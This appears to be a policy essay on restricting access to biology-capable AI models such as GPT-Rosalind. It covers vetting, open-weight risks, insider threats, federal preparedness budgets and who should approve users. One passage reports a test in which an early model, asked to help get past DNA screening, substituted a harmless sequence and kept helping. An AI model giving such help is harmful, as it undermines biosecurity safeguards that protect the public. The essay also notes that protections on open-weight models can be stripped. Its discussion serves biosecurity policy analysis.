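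Open-weight models are the most obvious threat to that advantage. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run it privately. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that users of a fully open model can remove its built-in protections and share it without oversight. The developer can't withdraw the model, because copies will probably remain available somewhere.

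If an open-weight model matched GPT-Rosalind nine months after defenders got access, a screening company that needs three months to improve its software would have the better version in use for six months before attackers had an equally capable model. A vaccine team that needs two years to reach human trials would still be in the laboratory. On this view, restricted access mostly helps defenders who build software.

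But the vaccine team keeps its work when the open model appears. If GPT-Rosalind let it finish an early stage nine months sooner, the vaccine could still arrive nine months sooner, and it would stay useful after attackers have the same model. A bigger doubt is whether the model speeds up the work at all. The named partners have not yet published evidence that it does.

Slow approval by OpenAI can also shorten the lead. An applicant who waits four months for access has only five months of the nine-month lead left. Developers could lengthen the lead by restricting data as well as models. Carter and Butchello write that when a model depends on unpublished training data, controlling the data is another way to control the model. Restricting data would do less to contain general models, which learn much of their biology from public papers.

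### What vetting can stop

Several biosecurity organizations favor some form of vetting, usually called "managed access". One proposal comes from Butchello, who works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, and Carter, a science policy consultant. They sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest level openly. Users of the other tools would have to show that they are legitimate. The checks could be lighter for tools used through an API, because the developer keeps the model and can monitor its use.

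Their framework is for specialized tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict protein structures. It doesn't directly cover GPT-Rosalind, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Jaime Yassif of NTI argues for managed access partly because it makes security features harder to remove, which is equally true for a general reasoning model.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a more direct argument for checking who the user is. SecureBio wrote three sets of questions: ones it thinks models should refuse for everyone, 144 harmless ones they should always answer, and 149 about dual-use research that they should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers.

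Scientists have also objected to restricted access, though mostly for reasons other than biosecurity. In 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, its program for predicting biological structures, without the code. Stephanie Wankowicz, James Fraser and other researchers protested in an open letter that other scientists could not properly check or build on the work. DeepMind released the code later that year. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone can now use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights.

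The same complaint applies to GPT-Rosalind. If Fourth Eon reports that the model improved its DNA screening, a scientist without access can't repeat the test. OpenAI could partly solve this by routinely giving independent testers access.

Carter and Butchello also want access to be fair, with criteria that let any legitimate researcher qualify, "even under diverse circumstances". A small public-health laboratory in a poor country may have a good reason to use GPT-Rosalind but no security staff to satisfy a reviewer. If OpenAI mostly approves institutions that handle paperwork well, it could leave out defenders in the places where outbreaks often start.

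A malicious insider is harder to screen out. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and U.S. senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the U.S. Army's main biodefense laboratory, who died before prosecutors charged him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, almost any vetting system would have approved the attacker, because his job gave him a good reason to ask about anthrax.

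An insider like that would also have gained less from an AI model than a novice, since he already had the skills and the material. Vetting keeps out most novices, who are the main concern behind the "High" grade. It would give much weaker protection with a "Critical" model, because experts are the people most likely to pass vetting.

Thieves could also take over approved users' accounts. If OpenAI approved 200 organizations with 50 users each, and one account in a thousand was stolen every year, that would be ten stolen accounts a year. Most of the thieves would probably want money or free computing. By comparison, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in June. Vetting therefore reduces the number of people who could misuse the less restricted model, though not to zero.

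CEPI, one of OpenAI's partners, is planning its own AI system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It calls managed access a "foundation" and sensibly wants to add cybersecurity, limits on biological data and models, and possibly an automated agent that watches for dangerous use. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had some comparable safeguards but no real-time blocking, so it depended more heavily on the vetting.

### Research on the threats themselves

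The dual-use problem is most serious when defenders study how a threat could get worse. Carter and Butchello give the example of AI tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads. APL's plan to characterize emerging threats could involve similar work.

Checking the purpose of a request doesn't fully solve this. When SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help get past DNA screening, an early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that the help could still apply to harmful sequences. But refusing every such request would also hinder developers of screening software.

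OpenAI could distinguish between projects on threats that already exist and projects on threats that someone might invent. Testing whether an approved drug still works against a virus taken from patients has an immediate benefit, and the virus is already circulating. Asking which further changes to the virus would defeat the drug can also be useful, but it creates a list that nobody had before. OpenAI could approve the first kind of project routinely and, before approving the second, require a written justification, extra monitoring and a plan for handling the results.

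Secrecy protects such results, but other countries might reasonably worry about American defense laboratories using a restricted AI model to study new threats in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but permits research for protective purposes, so governments judge one another's laboratories partly by their intentions. Publishing the general subjects of the projects would ease the worry a little and would give an attacker almost no useful information.

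### Laboratories, hospitals and the preparedness budget

Even if vetted defenders gain a lead, someone still has to use their findings to protect people. OpenAI partly concedes this in its action plan, writing that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and public-health operations. It also wrote that people should judge its work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures.

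Attackers also face physical obstacles, but they don't have to run clinical trials or make millions of safe doses. Suppose a model halves a two-month design stage for both sides. If the attacker's whole project takes eight months and the defender's takes twenty, the attacker saves 12.5% of the total and the defender only 5%. OpenAI could reply that restricted access denies attackers this help. That is a good reply while defenders have better models than attackers, but once attackers catch up, defenders are at a disadvantage because their projects take longer. This is a reason to put more effort into defenses that don't need clinical trials, such as DNA screening and cleaner indoor air.

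The last premise also depends on public spending, which OpenAI doesn't control. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the federal office that prepares for health emergencies. Its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes a total of $3.3 billion, $355 million less than in 2026. ASPR's table shows lower figures for both medical countermeasures and the national stockpile, although Buntz reported in May that the request would spare them.

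| Budget line | 2026, $ million | 2027 request, $ million | Change, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which funds the development of countermeasures | 1,050 | 654 | −396 |
| Project BioShield, which supports and buys countermeasures | 850 | 725 | −125 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | −62 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 0 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 10 | 327 | +317 |
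| Program Management and Operations | none | 290 | +290 |

ASPR labels the table "not comparably adjusted", so the figures don't correct for money moving between budget lines. Some of the apparent cut to BARDA may therefore be bookkeeping. For example, staff costs that BARDA used to pay could now be in the new management line. The table alone doesn't show that work on countermeasures would shrink by more than a third, but "spared" was too generous a description.

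These six lines together rise by about $24 million, so the overall cut must come from elsewhere in the agency. Most of it probably comes from ending the Hospital Preparedness Program. According to the nonprofit Trust for America's Health (TFAH, 2026), the program funds 62 recipients, covering every state, the territories and a few large cities, and is the main source of federal funding for preparing the health care system for disasters. Its budget was $307 million in 2026, and TFAH wanted $500 million for 2027.

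A model might help a hospital plan how to share beds during an outbreak, but it can't supply the beds or pay for the staff drills that test the plan.

Congress had not made these cuts by early December. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $105 million more for ASPR's medical countermeasures and $184 million more for readiness and emerging-threat programs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to its summary dated June 4, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The committee also backed the president's request to fully fund Biothreat Radar, a program for detecting new pathogens early. Its bill would still have cut the health department's budget by 4%, compared with the 12.5% cut the president wanted.

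The House committee's summary doesn't mention the Hospital Preparedness Program, the most disputed item, so its fate was still unclear. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft of the health bill on November 16. Two days later, the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026) explained that a stopgap law was keeping government spending at 2026 levels until December 11.

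A health department that loses half its analysts to budget cuts may need the model more than a fully staffed one. But someone still has to check the output, and a department that short of staff is likely to check it less carefully.

### Who should choose the defenders

The Washington Times (2026) reported that on June 2 President Trump "quietly signed" a revised executive order restoring the federal review process, less than two weeks after he had postponed the original order shortly before the launch. The revised order kept a voluntary period of early government access to new models but prohibited interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

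The signed order also gives the government up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, still treated the order as a sharp change for an administration that had favored leaving AI companies alone.

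The order did little to settle who should get access to a biology model. It applies to models with advanced hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking. It also concerns what happens before a model is released, while the question for Rosalind Biodefense is who may use one afterwards. On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework the order called for, but the official who confirmed this gave no details.

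There is a reasonable case for letting OpenAI decide who gets access. The company knows what its model can do, sees how customers use it and can cut off an account within minutes. It could start in May, while the government was still debating a review process. A federal licensing office would have needed a law, a budget and staff who understood both AI and virology, and the defenders' lead might have disappeared before it opened.

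The argument against restricted access is that OpenAI makes the model, sells it to some customers and decides who is safe enough to use it. The company has a commercial reason to approve large customers and a reputational reason to reject obscure ones. Rejected applicants can't appeal to an independent body. Carter and Butchello ask for criteria that are "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied", but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applies its criteria consistently.

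Critics of the June order object to voluntary arrangements more generally. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argued in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* that AI companies need oversight and can't be trusted to act responsibly on their own. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to act. Neither was discussing Rosalind Biodefense, but their argument applies to it because OpenAI could loosen its review at any time without outside approval.

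The United States already vets access to dangerous biological materials through the Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories must register before they can keep certain pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. The government could build a similar system for the most capable biology models. Government vetting would not solve the insider problem, since the Army had trusted Ivins too. But it would apply the same rules to every developer, and the officials running it would have to answer to Congress and the courts.

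However, government involvement is not always public or accountable. A private request like the one Axios reported over GPT-5.6 gives a rejected laboratory no more rights than OpenAI's own review does, and officials could favor political friends. Whether decisions follow published rules or private discretion matters more than whether a company or the White House makes them.

Splitting the work between the government and developers would probably work best. The government could set minimum criteria, require developers to report serious misuse and provide a way to appeal, while developers carried out the checks and monitored the accounts. NTI promotes managed access by developers and has also endorsed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would set up a federal framework for biotechnology security.

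### Anthropic's vetted model

Anthropic is also making these decisions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, 2026, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind extra training in biology as well as looser limits, so its vetted users get a different model than the public does. Anthropic gives its vetted users the public model under different safeguards. One advantage is that these users don't fall behind when the general model improves. A biodefense team using GPT-Rosalind-5.5 might find in November that a newer general model is better at virology but refuses more of the team's questions.

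Anthropic's approach also depends more on the public safeguards, because anyone who got around Fable's protections would have access to the same underlying abilities as Mythos users. OpenAI can in principle keep specialized skills out of its public models, but the small differences between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that it had gained little safety this way by June.

The two programs also differ in purpose. Anthropic's biology route is for biomedical research in general, so it is closer to OpenAI's ordinary commercial offer than to Rosalind Biodefense. A cancer laboratory could apply to either company, but a group that models school closures would fit better in OpenAI's sponsored program.

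Because two companies run separate reviews, a legitimate laboratory that one of them wrongly rejects can apply to the other. An attacker can do the same and needs to fool only the less careful reviewer. If each company had a 5% chance of approving a particular malicious applicant, and the reviews were independent, the applicant would have nearly a 10% chance of getting access to at least one model. Sharing warnings about suspicious applicants would reduce that risk but could also spread one company's mistake to the other, so a rejected laboratory would need a way to appeal.
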